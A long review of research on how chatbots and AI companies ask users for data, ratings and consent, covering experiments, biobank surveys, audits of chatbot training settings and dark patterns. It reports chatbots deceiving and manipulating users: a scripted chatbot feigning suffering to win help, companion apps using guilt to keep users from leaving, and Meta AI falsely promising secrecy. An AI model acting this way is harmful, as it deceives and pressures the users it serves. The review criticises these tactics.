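None of these experiments isolates the effect of an appeal to duty, community or science. That would require randomly varying the moral reason while keeping the chatbot, the request and the facts the same. Zhan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested no prosocial appeal. Genç and colleagues varied the chatbot's manner and kept the cause the same. Hackenburg and colleagues compared one kind of argument from an AI with whatever the fundraisers chose to say. They also had no group that read the same facts in a leaflet, so their trial can't show how much the conversation added.

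Petrova and colleagues come closest, because their categories include moral appeals. The group of strategies covering norms, morality and values appeared in 72% of the conversations and had no reliable link with donating. Replies to 43 messages that appealed to a shared identity, roughly an appeal to community, were less positive than average. But nobody assigned these appeals at random, and a typical persuader used four or five strategies in one conversation, so it is hard to tell what effect any one of them had.

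The data-donation experiments by Wildemann and Ambach and by Chen and Pino each gave all their participants the same reason to donate, and neither had a chatbot make the request. It is therefore still an open question whether "do your part" would collect more data, or cause more resentment, if it came from a chatbot that had just been helpful.

### When the chatbot says it needs help

A chatbot can also present a user's contribution to a company as a favour to the chatbot itself, for example by saying, "I'm still learning, and I need your help."

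Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, studied how people respond to a chatbot in difficulty. They had 244 people label 20 pictures with the help of a chatbot, after telling them clearly that it was an AI. The chatbot got the first 12 pictures right and the last eight wrong. It then apologised and blamed its working conditions, citing dust, poor cooling and long hours. Some people worked with "AI-Bot-002" and others with "Jamie", which had a human silhouette as its profile picture. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot expressed feelings such as sadness and self-blame, and whether it used emojis.

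All three humanlike features led people to write more comforting messages. Only the emotional language reliably raised people's average stated willingness to help the chatbot, for example by correcting a wrong label, apparently by arousing empathy. Average willingness rose modestly, from 3.76 to 4.11 on a five-point scale, and was measured with a single question that didn't commit anyone to doing any work. People may find it easier to offer a sad chatbot kind words than to spend time or give up privacy for it.

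Still, some replies show how strong the feeling can be. One participant wrote, "The sadness seems real and it seems cruel not to comfort it." Another knew that the chatbot couldn't feel emotions but wanted to cheer it up anyway. Others saw no point in comforting a program. Those who felt sorry for it were uncomfortable ignoring its distress even though they had been told it was an AI. If such a chatbot asked for a rating, users could feel social pressure to give one, even though refusing would hurt no person. The pressure might be stronger in a companion app, where a user may have talked to the same character for months.

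Whether the chatbot's request is fair depends on what "I need your help" means. If the chatbot can't tell which of two files a user wants to edit, it does need her answer, and she benefits from giving it. "Your rating helps me improve" is true only in a looser sense, because the company may use the rating to train a later model, which could benefit the company and perhaps other users. The word "me" refers to neither, so the user isn't told who may benefit, which she would need to know to decide whether the favour is worth doing.

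A chatbot's claim to be suffering is harder to defend. The researchers scripted the complaints about dust and long hours, which is reasonable in an experiment. A company that did the same to collect ratings would be inventing a victim, like a charity that made up a hungry child. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could have interests that matter morally, but a scripted complaint is no evidence that the system making it does. Even if it did, a thumbs up would not obviously serve those interests, since the company uses ratings to change how its models behave.

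Li and colleagues see benefits in such designs. They cite research suggesting that people feel better after comforting a chatbot, and propose that a companion chatbot might express sadness so that its users can enjoy helping it. Someone who knows the sadness is simulated may enjoy it as she would a sad film. Li and colleagues also recommend that chatbots show vulnerability, such as uncertainty, when they need help with a task. This is useful if the uncertainty is real, because the user learns where her judgement is needed.

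They also suggest, more troublingly, that designers could keep users from trusting a chatbot too much by limiting its emotional language during a task and adding such language afterwards, when the AI needs help or feedback. The chatbot would then become emotional just when the company wanted something from the user.

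## Surveys and interviews with people who were asked

Experiments can show that one wording gets more agreement than another, but they seldom show what people thought they were agreeing to or why they agreed. Researchers have to ask them to find out. The answers call for some caution because people like to give reasons that make them look good, and because those who fill in a questionnaire about helping researchers may be more willing to help than those who don't.

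### What people say moves them

In *Psychology of personal data donation*, Skatova and Goulding (2019) asked 1,300 people whether they would donate their supermarket loyalty-card data for health research. This record of what someone buys can reveal a lot about their diet, drinking and medicines. About 54% said they probably would donate and 31% said they probably wouldn't.

Participants then rated their agreement with 30 statements about possible reasons. The researchers kept 18 of these and sorted them into groups that people tended to answer alike:

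| Reason for donating | Average agreement (1 to 5) | Link with willingness (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Social duty | 2.99 | 0.68 |
| Understanding the purpose | 4.00 | 0.05 |
| Guilt, reputation and self-image | 2.09 | −0.13 |

The last column comes from a regression, which in effect compares people who are alike in age, gender, the other reasons and general measures of helpfulness. A person one standard deviation higher on duty was 0.68 standard deviations more willing to donate. General altruism barely predicted willingness to donate, which fits Hartl and Schnurr's later finding in the UK.

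Some of the figure for duty comes from the wording of the questionnaire, so it supports telling people to "do your part" less strongly than it seems to. Four of the five duty statements say that the person would donate, such as "I would automatically offer my data". Someone who doesn't want to donate has to disagree with these, whatever she thinks about her duties. People who had just said they would donate may also have then described their choice as a duty. Like Hartl and Schnurr, the researchers measured people's sense of duty without trying to create it.

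The tiny coefficient for purpose is also easy to misread. Nearly everyone, willing or not, agreed that their decision would depend on how the data was used, so agreement didn't distinguish the two groups, even though purpose may matter a great deal to both.

Few people agreed that they would donate to relieve guilt or win praise, and those who did were slightly less willing to donate than others with the same sense of duty. These motives may be rare, but people may also dislike admitting to them or fail to notice them. Probably few of the Chicago householders who gave $5 to a collector would say in a survey that they did it to end an awkward moment.

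Skatova and Goulding recruited through university mailing lists, and 69% of those who finished were students. Another 270 people dropped out after saying whether they would donate. Less willing people were slightly more likely to drop out, so those who gave reasons were, on average, more willing to donate than the group that started.

*Donating Health Data to Research*, a survey of people who track their own health data, found that self-interest went with more willingness to donate, the opposite of Skatova and Goulding's result. The paper suggests that the results differ because Skatova and Goulding surveyed a cross-section of the population, but they did not. Its own participants came mainly through social media and were mostly young, educated and female. Neither survey can show how common these motives are among the public.

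*Genetic tests as the strongest motivator of cooperation between participants and biobanks* (Majchrowska, Pawlikowski and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,100 adults chosen to match the Polish population. It found that 58% would give a blood sample to a biobank. Asked what would encourage them, 77% chose genetic tests for their own risk of disease and 65% chose a small payment. About 70% thought donors should be paid. The list of encouragements didn't include helping other people, so the survey can't show whether self-interest or altruism matters more. The results do suggest that many people who are willing to help would also like something in return, which a request that mentions only the benefit to "everyone" doesn't offer.

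### Uses that change people's minds

People who agree to a broad request usually have some idea of what it covers. De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016), in *The moral concerns of biobank donors*, tested how people respond when they are told about specific uses. They described a fictional biobank to a national sample of about 1,600 American adults and explained that a committee would review every study. They first asked whether people would let the biobank use their tissue and medical information for any research it allowed, without further consent. They then asked again, naming one possible use at a time.

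| Use named in the question | Share willing to give |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Making stem cells with the donor's genetic code | 70.1% |
| Growing human organs in pigs | 64.2% |
| Tracing the origins of ethnic groups | 64.0% |
| Finding genes that make some people more violent | 58.1% |
| Vaccines against new biological weapons, which might mean developing such weapons | 56.5% |
| Patents and profits for companies | 55.2% |
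| Safer and more effective abortion methods | 49.5% |

The fall for patents is the most relevant to companies that ask for data. Willingness dropped by 13 percentage points even though the question reminded people that most new drugs come from commercial companies. Opposition to abortion research came mainly from conservatives and people who wanted abortion restricted. But political views made no detectable difference to the answers about patents, so unease about profit seems widespread.

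De Vries and colleagues also stress that 70% of those who first said yes refused at least one of the seven uses. This probably overstates the change. They counted the upper half of a six-point scale as willing, so someone who moved from "slightly agree" to "slightly disagree" counted as refusing. If each of the seven answers had an independent 16% chance of falling in the lower half at random, about 70% of people would refuse at least one use. The researchers also introduced the seven questions by warning that some research might conflict with donors' beliefs, which invited people to look for objections. But random variation can't easily explain why abortion and patents lowered willingness so much more than pig organs did.

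The researchers call such concerns "non-welfare interests", meaning interests in what happens to a gift even if it never affects the giver. Removing names from the samples does not protect these interests. A chatbot user might likewise not want her chats to help build a weapon, even if nobody could trace them to her. An appeal to "science" or "everyone" leaves such a person to imagine uses she approves of. In Skatova and Goulding's survey, which randomly assigned people to different recipients, leaving the recipient unnamed did not reduce willingness to give. Sixty percent were willing to give to an unnamed health charity or research organisation, compared with 51% for Cancer Research UK and 50% for a university medical school, though only the gap between the unnamed organisation and the medical school was statistically reliable.

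All these people answered hypothetical questions, which researchers usually treat as a weakness. De Vries and colleagues point out that real decisions aren't obviously a better guide to what people want, because a patient in a clinic may feel pressure to donate or may give up on a long consent form.

### Asked in hospital

Interviews with patients support that worry. For *It is not a big deal*, Antonova and Eritsyan (2022) interviewed 13 people who had just donated to a hospital biobank in St Petersburg and three of the medical specialists who recruited donors. The donors were pregnant women, heart patients and people with multiple sclerosis. Most took between a few seconds and 15 minutes to decide, often while signing other papers about their treatment. Three of the women who had given birth said they hadn't signed a consent form.

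Many donors wanted to help others, but some misunderstood how their samples would help. The biobank stored samples for research, but one donor thought doctors would turn to it first when a patient urgently needed a donor. She hoped her sample would be in "the right place" at the right time. Antonova and Eritsyan attribute the confusion to the word "donation", which Russians associate with giving blood. Another donor had noticed the difference and called hers "passive donation" because it wouldn't directly save a life.

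The interviews are too few to show how common the mistake is. But they show that a person can respond to a moral reason that doesn't apply, even if no one has lied to her. The word "donate" on a chatbot's settings page could mislead users in the same way.

Other donors hardly had a reason for donating. Six used Russian set phrases such as "it's not a big deal" or "if it has to be done, it has to be done", which people say when they go along with a request without looking into it. Several pregnant women had no use for the placenta and were happy for someone else to have it. The recruiters thought the main attraction was a free check-up. The interviews included no one who had refused.

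For *Patients' decision to contribute to a biobank*, Bosisio, Barazzetti and colleagues (2020) interviewed 22 patients at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland, including six who had refused. They also held group discussions with ten recruiters, whose job was to help patients decide for themselves, not to persuade them. Even so, three spoke of "selling" consent. One described himself as an ambassador for the biobank and a representative of the hospital.

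The biobank's recruiters wore white coats, and several patients took them for doctors, nurses or researchers. Some of the recruiters were nurses. One patient trusted the biobank because she trusted "people that make those studies", though the person she had met was a recruiter. Another felt captive because he couldn't leave his room. A third had been waiting for news about his recovery and insurance when "suddenly someone had time to visit me" to ask for his consent.

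Most of the patients who discussed the recruiter's influence denied that it had affected their decision. They may be right, but people are poor at judging this kind of influence, and one patient said that the recruiter's kindness had helped to persuade him. Some also found agreeing rewarding. "I feel worthy," said one, who was ill and could do little else for others at the time. The request was not exploitative merely because it met a need. A sick person may be glad to be useful, and about 15% of the patients the biobank approached between 2013 and mid-2015 did refuse.

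Most of the reasons for refusing were sensible. Patients disliked agreeing to research that nobody had yet defined, adding to drug companies' income, or giving out personal data that might be used for other purposes. But one refused partly because the patient in the next bed could hear, and another because he was too distressed to decide. The hospital later stopped these visits and began sending the form to emergency patients two weeks after they went home.

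One recruiter said that a nurse has something to give the patient, "whilst we, we have something to ask". A chatbot that helps a user and then asks for her data plays both roles in the same voice, so she may find it even harder to tell them apart than the patients in Lausanne did.

### What chatbot users expect

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. About 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, which put them above emails and below phone calls. Average agreement that their chats would stay private was only 40 out of 100, where 50 was neutral. Yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. A person can doubt that a service is private and still need its help, so these disclosures don't show indifference to privacy.

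The researchers then showed each participant 30 short scenarios in which an outside organisation received the participant's ChatGPT conversations. The recipient, purpose, type of conversation and safeguards varied at random. Participants rated how appropriate each scenario was and how much it would concern them.

The purpose of sharing chats had no detectable effect on how appropriate respondents found it. They rated sharing chats to study AI's risks to society about as appropriate as sharing them to personalise advertising, and they rated sharing with a university no higher than sharing with an insurance company. The estimates are precise enough to rule out differences of more than a few points on the 100-point scale.

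Safeguards had a small effect. Ratings of appropriateness fell by about four points if nobody had told users about the collection, two if their personal details remained in the chats, and one if the chats weren't anonymous. Tran and colleagues conclude that being asked in advance mattered most. Their figures support a weaker claim, since people who had only been told about the collection rated it almost the same as people who had been asked for consent. Even with consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details, a hospital's use of the chats to improve users' experience of AI scored only about 41, on the inappropriate side of neutral.

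This is hard to reconcile with the American biobank survey, or with the Swiss trial, in which two-thirds of the people who had a control panel limited their chats to academic research. Differences in format may explain much of the conflict. De Vries and colleagues changed one thing at a time and drew attention to it, and the Swiss panel made people choose a purpose. Someone who reads 30 similar paragraphs with seven changing details may stop noticing the purpose. Tran and colleagues suggest instead that people object to any sharing of their chats, whoever gets them. None of the stories described OpenAI itself training on the chats, which is what users normally face, so the survey does not show whether "for everyone" would make that more acceptable.

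It also didn't ask whether people knew what their own data settings were. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the large developers train on chats by default, and that Microsoft and Meta may combine them with data from their other products. People may suspect that chats aren't private without knowing this. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said that working with a privacy panel had made them think more about privacy or become more careful. One said it had "opened my eyes to how much data I was feeding the chatbots". These people had used chatbots before, but they noticed what they were typing only when given a task that involved censoring personal data.

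### Other people in the data

A user who shares a chat about her marriage also shares information about her husband. In Tran and colleagues' survey, 21% of users had discussed personal relationships with ChatGPT, but the stories about consent mentioned only the user's consent.

Among 18 online daters who donated private messages, some held that the benefit of donating mattered more than their partner's consent. This argument has some merit, since research on such messages might protect other people. But the donor gets to feel generous while the partner also loses some privacy. An appeal to the common good can make this worse, because the more good donors believe they are doing, the more easily they can overrule a partner who isn't there to object.

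Hospitals give people more occasion to think about this, and they prompt conversations that a switch on a settings page does not. Some of the pregnant women in St Petersburg asked whether the donor would be the mother or the child, and four consulted their husbands. A recruiter in Lausanne thought it wrong to ask teenagers over 16 without involving their parents, although the rules allowed it.

A chatbot in a group chat may have access to messages from people who never chose to use it. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study of Discord, Telegram, WhatsApp and Slack users, many of whom underestimated what such chatbots could access, including deleted messages. Even users who knew a lot about this access typically kept using the chatbots because they were useful.

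### Asking for ratings

Companies ask users for ratings far more often than for consent, but there is less research on why people give ratings. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 for *Constraining Participation*. They recruited partly through forums for AI enthusiasts and looked for people who had given feedback, so their sample poorly represents users who never rate anything.

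When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it asked users to report harmful answers and help it understand new risks. It also held a contest for such feedback, with $500 in credits for the winners. Someone who entered may have wanted to protect other people, win the prize or both, so nobody could tell from the number of entries how well the appeal to safety had worked.

Cooper and Zafiroglu also argue that thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons encourage quick, individual judgements of the chatbot's performance and discourage discussion among users about its social effects. This fits poorly with appeals to community, because the company invites users to contribute as members of a group, but each of them votes alone and has no say in the group's goals.

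In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with the online marketplace eBay to design a better feedback form and tested it with 13 American buyers and sellers. They first examined how 32 AI products ask for feedback. Common faults were hard-to-find requests, unclear wording and too little attention to what users would gain. If the button is hard to find, a message that makes people feel selfish for not rating will be unfair to those who didn't know they could. A clearer button might bring in more ratings without an appeal to conscience.

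## Audits of consent and feedback requests in chatbots

In the experiments and surveys, researchers wrote most of the requests themselves. To learn what companies ask of users, other researchers have audited working chatbots by collecting their policies, settings and replies and checking them against a list of practices. An audit can establish what a company tells users and what happens if users do nothing, but not why the company chose its wording or whether the wording changed anyone's mind. Some auditors have still drawn conclusions about both.

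### The charge against "for everyone"

The most direct charge comes from *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, the full study of the 28 documents that Stanford HAI summarised. Its researchers read the policies, help pages and notices that applied to six chatbots in May 2025, including six documents for OpenAI alone. They found that all six developers train on chats by default, including Anthropic, which changed its policy shortly before they published. The finding is doubtful for Amazon, whose privacy policy didn't mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon might use interactions to improve its services, "including AI models", and their own table lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified".

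In ChatGPT, the text accompanying "Improve the model for everyone" asked users to allow training on their content, "which makes ChatGPT better for you and everyone who uses it". The researchers point out that OpenAI could have written "improve the model" or "improve the model for you". They call the "for everyone" wording guilt-shaming, "designed to invoke users' guilt", and argue that it aligns the company's interests with the public good.

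The researchers' only evidence about the design is its wording. A designer who wanted people to feel selfish might have picked "for everyone", but so might one who wanted a friendly label or thought the phrase was accurate. They also didn't measure the label's effect on users, who might feel guilty or generous, or might not read it.

The name also fits poorly because ChatGPT's users refuse by flipping a switch, and no wording insults them for doing so. The complaint still has some merit, because the switch is on by default and a user who wants privacy has to turn off "Improve the model for everyone", which sounds like refusing to help other people. A switch labelled "Train on my chats" would give her the same control without implying that.

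The claim in the label may well be true. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as it stood in June 2026, OpenAI says that sharing makes its models more accurate and improves their "general capabilities and safety". That is believable if it means everyone's chats combined. OpenAI also says that sharing makes its models better at solving "your specific problems", which is harder to believe because one person's chats make no noticeable difference. So "for everyone" is a more accurate label than "for you", an alternative the researchers suggest.

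Critics have a better argument in OpenAI's treatment of businesses. A law firm's chats could also improve the model for everyone, but OpenAI doesn't train on them unless the firm opts in. Firms have secrets to keep and can take large contracts elsewhere. But many individuals also type in other people's secrets, and the benefit to everyone can't explain why individuals have to opt out while firms can choose whether to opt in. The researchers infer that OpenAI probably also trains by default on the chats of users as young as 13, because its policies didn't mention treating them differently. If so, the label gives children who can't legally consent a moral reason to share their chats.

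The study's other example is Microsoft, which told users of its Copilot chatbot that more varied conversations would help its models understand "regional languages, geographies, cultural references" and trending topics. The researchers read this as an appeal to diversity and inclusion. In their view, such appeals present data sharing as good for both sides and leave out the risks.

Microsoft's reason is more informative than OpenAI's because it hints at why some chats are more valuable than others. However, users see the same sentence whether or not their chats are unusual. Microsoft also said that it removes names, phone numbers and other identifying details before training, and that it doesn't train on the contents of uploaded files. None of the other five described removing such details from chats. Microsoft therefore did more than the others to acknowledge that chats can be sensitive,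 though it didn't explain what could go wrong.

The researchers say it is practically impossible to isolate the effect of any one piece of training data, which makes the risk to a user hard to estimate. The benefit of her data is just as hard to estimate, but the companies mention only the benefit in their appeals.

The default probably matters much more than the label. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of users open the settings page and one in five of them leave the switch on because of the words "for everyone". The label would then determine the outcome for 1% of users, and the default would determine it for the 95% who never open the page.

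### Four uses under one label

In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026), a law professor in Grenoble, compared the policies and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in February 2026. The comparison found that when companies say "help improve", the phrase can refer to at least four things: training future models on the chats, using them to adjust a model's behavior after its main training (for example through reinforcement learning), building software that detects abuse, and fixing bugs and planning new features.

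A user might be glad to help a company catch fraudsters but not want to help it plan a premium feature. A single switch doesn't let her accept one use and refuse the other, unlike the control panel in the Swiss referendum experiment.

Christakis repeats the complaint that ChatGPT's label invokes guilt instead of explaining how OpenAI uses the data. The label doesn't explain this, but the accompanying text, which his footnote quotes, did mention training. A more serious omission is that people may read the chats. All five companies reserve the right to allow this, but only Gemini's interface warned users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Companies can keep some reviewed chats for up to three years after the user deletes them.

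Christakis asked all five chatbots whether an academic's unpublished ideas could leak to other users. Each first called the risk very low or negligible, then acknowledged that training could carry ideas into later answers. A user who read only the first sentence would have missed that warning. ChatGPT added that the risk was higher for a new named concept or an original framework. Christakis asked each chatbot only once, and he warns that chatbots are unreliable sources on their makers' practices.

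DeepSeek was the hardest to assess. According to its policy, users could opt out of training, but Christakis couldn't find a clear description of where to do it or what they would lose by opting out.

### Ratings that override an opt-out

At OpenAI, one rating can release a whole conversation for training, even if the user has opted out. Christakis found the same rule for xAI's Grok. xAI explained the rule on a help page but not beside the opt-out itself. He says that at least two companies do this, and the practice is probably more widespread, since Google and Anthropic also collect much more than the rated answer.

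Developers can learn little from a thumbs-down unless they can see the question, and the cause of a bad answer may lie several messages back. But they seldom need the whole conversation. For example, a solicitor might turn off training because she discusses clients' cases with ChatGPT. If she ends a long chat by asking about train times and clicks the thumbs-down to report a wrong answer, OpenAI may then train on the part of the chat about her client.

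OpenAI describes feedback as something that users who have opted out "can still choose" to give. The solicitor chose to report a mistake, but she chose to hand over the chat only if she knew that her click would do both. Christakis writes that such users consent again "unknowingly". He studied documents, not users, so he can't know how many have read the help page, but his guess is reasonable because a thumbs-down looks like a comment on one answer.

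The rule most disadvantages careful, helpful people. A user who has opted out gives up the whole conversation if she reports a dangerous error to protect others, but her opt-out stays intact if she never rates anything. The company doesn't have to appeal to her conscience, because she already wants to help.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic moved from opt-in to opt-out training in 2025, giving up what Christakis calls a significant selling point for people who cared about privacy. The training switch in its pop-up was on by default, so existing users who accepted the new terms without changing it also agreed to training. Christakis still counts this as one of the more visible opt-outs in his study.

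The switch also determines how long Anthropic can keep chats in its back-end systems, up to five years with training on and 30 days with it off. A user who thinks of "help improve" as a small favour may not realise that she is also agreeing to longer storage. She can override the five-year period by deleting a chat. If she reopens an old chat, her current training setting applies to it.

In its announcement, Anthropic said that models take years to develop and that keeping chats for longer helps it recognise patterns of misuse. Both are good reasons to keep chats for more than a month, but they don't explain why the period has to be five years, or why a user can't agree to training with a shorter storage period.

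The announcement also asked users to help fight scams and abuse. But Anthropic's help page says the company may use chats flagged by its safety software to improve its safety models, even when training is off. The company can already learn from many of the chats most likely to involve scams. Ordinary chats could still help, because training a filter also requires examples of harmless messages, and the software will miss some abuse. But a user who leaves training on mainly to fight fraud is probably contributing less than the announcement suggested.

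Anthropic has since changed the label. Christakis recorded it as "Help Improve Claude" in February 2026, and by late August it appeared on the help page as "Help Improve our AI models". Neither label mentions chats, but the new one is clearer about who gets the help. Claude is the name of the character that users talk to, and someone it has just helped might see the old label as a chance to return the favour. "Our AI models" reminds users that a company owns the models.

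### The settings side by side

Christakis recorded most of the details in this table in February 2026. OpenAI still trained on consumers' chats by default in June, and the wording for Claude dates from August.

| Setting | Appeal | Default | Facts given | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: "Improve the model for everyone" | Benefit to all users | On | Accompanying text mentions training; a help page explains the rule on ratings | None stated |
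| Claude: "Help Improve our AI models" | Helping the company's models | On | A help page explains the exceptions for flagged chats and past training | None stated; Anthropic stores chats for less time |
| Gemini: "Keep Activity" | None in the label | On | The interface warns about human reviewers | Loss of saved chats and, outside the EEA and UK, of personalisation |
| Gemini: use of live recordings | Better services "for everyone" | Off | A help page says "Keep Activity" still covers transcripts | Nothing to refuse |
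| Grok: training on public data and chats | None | On | The setting names training; a help page explains the rule on ratings | None stated |

Grok's setting comes closest to the plain wording that critics of ChatGPT's label would prefer. It asks users to allow their "interactions, inputs, and results" to be used for training, and gives no moral reason. But it is also on by default, so plainer wording doesn't necessarily give users more say. The wording may also be incomplete, because since January 2026 the terms of X, the social network where many people use Grok, have let X use prompts and outputs "for any purpose". According to Christakis, this appears to undercut the opt-out.

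Google says recordings from Gemini's live voice feature would improve its services for everyone, but it leaves the setting off by default. It can't use the recordings for improvement unless users agree, so its appeal has to persuade them. OpenAI, whose setting is on by default, gets most of its chats from people who never read its appeal.

Google states the most serious consequence for refusing. With "Keep Activity" off, Gemini stores chats for only up to 72 hours. Many people return to the same chat for weeks to work on a project or follow a health problem, so a user may leave the setting on because she needs her history, not out of guilt or generosity. Although the label has no shaming language, she has a stronger reason to give in than a ChatGPT user does.

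### More obstacles than insults

Kraczon and Sherman (2026), in *Good Luck Opting Out*, examined how 38 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, let people refuse the sale and sharing of their data. They did the work for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group. They found eight manipulative patterns, such as confusing language, hidden links and boxes ticked in advance. At least 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made people submit several forms.

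Guilt wording wasn't among the eight, although Kraczon and Sherman describe it in their review of earlier research. This suggests that large companies rely more on tiring people out than on shaming them. But the evidence is indirect, because the two looked at forms for people who had already decided to refuse. A moral appeal would be more useful to a company in a pop-up aimed at everyone. They also didn't examine switches for AI training.

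They also criticise companies that give users no clear way to refuse the sale of their data. This matters less if the company doesn't sell data, and all five companies in Christakis's study promise not to sell users' chats. Sharing data for advertising is a separate worry, especially now that OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT.

Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, took a broader approach for the Center for Democracy & Technology, another American advocacy group. They collected dark patterns from research on websites, games and other technology, chose 37 that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples. They counted a pattern even if nobody intended it, because a language model can produce manipulative text that no designer wrote.

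Their list shows what to look for, but not how common any of it is. Kraczon and Sherman cite a survey of shopping websites that did measure this, finding 1,818 dark patterns on about 53,000 product pages.

Some of Joshi and colleagues' examples are weak. When they asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture for a feng shui design, both chatbots asked for the room's dimensions. The researchers classify this as prompting people to share more than they intended, though they concede that such questions can be helpful. It is hard to recommend furniture without knowing the size of the room. They apply the label "Safety Blackmail" to another response, in which ChatGPT offered to help interpret lab results if the user shared the details, and suggested leaving out her name and ID number.

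Joshi and colleagues' best example is from Meta AI. When they said they wanted to share a secret, it replied, "your secret's safe with me", and when they pressed it, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul". Meta trains on these chats without offering an opt-out, and contractors who reviewed chats have told reporters that they routinely saw information that identified users. Joshi and colleagues warn that a chatbot may answer differently another time, so one exchange doesn't show how often Meta AI makes such promises. But a false promise of secrecy can do more harm than a warmly worded label on a switch, because it comes just as the user is deciding what to reveal.

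They also report that a researcher lost two years of work when he turned off ChatGPT's "data consent" option and the system deleted his history. This account contradicts OpenAI's assurance that users who turn off training keep their chats, so the deletion may have been a fault or involved a different setting.

Joshi and colleagues include confirm-shaming, another name for guilt-shaming, but all their examples involve chatbots trying to stop users from leaving, not requests for data or feedback.

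### Companions that plead with users to stay

Most of the figures behind those examples come from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They tested six popular apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye chosen at random from a list. They repeated this 200 times per app, and two of the researchers classified the replies.

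| App | Replies classed as emotionally manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation. Including it lowers the average to about 31%. Flourish's score shows that a companion app can let users leave without pleading with them to stay, but one app isn't enough evidence to tell whether its business model is the reason.

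The average also covers tactics that differ greatly in force. The most common was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say out of politeness. Accusations of neglect, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?", made up 21% of the manipulative replies, or about 8% of all replies from the five apps. Some of the clinginess may also have been role-play, because the researchers picked popular characters at random on three of the apps, and some of those characters may be possessive by design.

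These replies were meant to keep users talking. The researchers' categories don't include requests for data, ratings or consent, so the audit doesn't measure how often chatbots use guilt to get them. But longer chats give a company more text, so a chatbot that pleads with users to stay can collect more data without asking for it.

In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie, said goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Those who received the neutral farewell stayed for 16 seconds on average, compared with 98 seconds for those given a hint that Jessie had one more thing to say. The plea about neglect, "I exist solely for you", had the smallest effect of the manipulative replies, at 42 seconds.

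De Freitas and colleagues asked people about their feelings afterwards and found that curiosity and anger explained some of the extra engagement, while guilt and enjoyment did not. They suggest that a single short conversation may not create enough of a bond to make people feel guilty. People who have talked to the same companion for a long time might react differently.

Politeness may be a better explanation for some of them. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the person answered a manipulative reply. About 43% answered politely, and 75% repeated that they were leaving. When Jessie said it feared being left alone, one participant reassured it, "You have been more than enough". Like some of the Chicago householders, these people seem to have found it awkward to refuse, even though no person was present. If Jessie had asked for a rating at that point, some might have given one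 just to leave on good terms, but the experiment didn't test this.

Pleading can also drive customers away. In another of the experiments, manipulative farewells made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive. Milder methods may be safer. Kraczon and Sherman cite research in which mild dark patterns more than doubled sign-ups for a dubious service without the backlash that aggressive ones provoked.

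## Cases in which contributions were later put to other uses

An audit records what a company asked for on a particular day, but it can take years to find out how the contributions were used, and by then people can seldom withdraw them. Several organisations that asked for help with work of general benefit later used the contributions in commercial products, or passed them to a company that did.

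Putting contributions to a different use can involve different faults, though critics often call it deception. Suppose a company asks people to record their voices "for research into speech disorders". If it has no intention of doing that research, it is lying. If it does the research but also plans to sell a voice assistant trained on the recordings, without saying so, the fault is omission. If it thinks of the voice assistant only five years later, its original request was honest, and it is at fault only if it should have gone back to the speakers before changing the purpose. Outsiders rarely know when an organisation made its plans, so they find it hard to tell an omission from a later change of purpose.

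Case histories can't show how common any of these faults is, because they leave out companies that used people's data exactly as they said they would. Cases become public when a reporter, a blogger or a lawyer notices something odd.

### Books, maps and reCAPTCHA

Websites use tests called CAPTCHAs to keep out automated programs. The original tests made visitors type distorted letters that computers couldn't read. In 2007 Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced a version called reCAPTCHA. In the university's *Stop Spam. Read Books*, he estimated that people lost more than 150,000 hours a day to these tests. He wanted to use that time to digitise books for the Internet Archive, a non-profit library. The American Historical Association (2007) added reCAPTCHA to its own web forms and told readers that the Archive would make the books available for free.

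Some visitors saw the appeal next to the puzzle. Jenny (2013), a blogger trying to buy One Direction tickets from Ticketmaster, copied down the notice, which said that by typing the words she was helping to "digitize books from the Internet Archive and preserve literature" written before computers.

*reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that asked each website visitor to type two words. The system already knew one word and used it to check that the visitor was human. The other came from a scanned page and was one that text-recognition programs had failed to read reliably. If the visitor got the known word right, their reading of the unknown word counted as one vote, while each of two programs' guesses counted as half a vote. A reading needed 2.5 votes to be accepted, so two people who agreed with each other and with one program were enough. In the first year,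 visitors deciphered over 440 million words, and by the end of that year, matching their pace would have taken more than 1,500 professional typists working full time. In a test on old newspaper articles, the system got 99.1% of words right.

This took visitors very little effort. In user tests, people solved a reCAPTCHA in about 13 seconds, roughly the same time they took to solve an ordinary CAPTCHA with seven random characters. A test that showed only the known word would presumably have been quicker, but few websites offered one.

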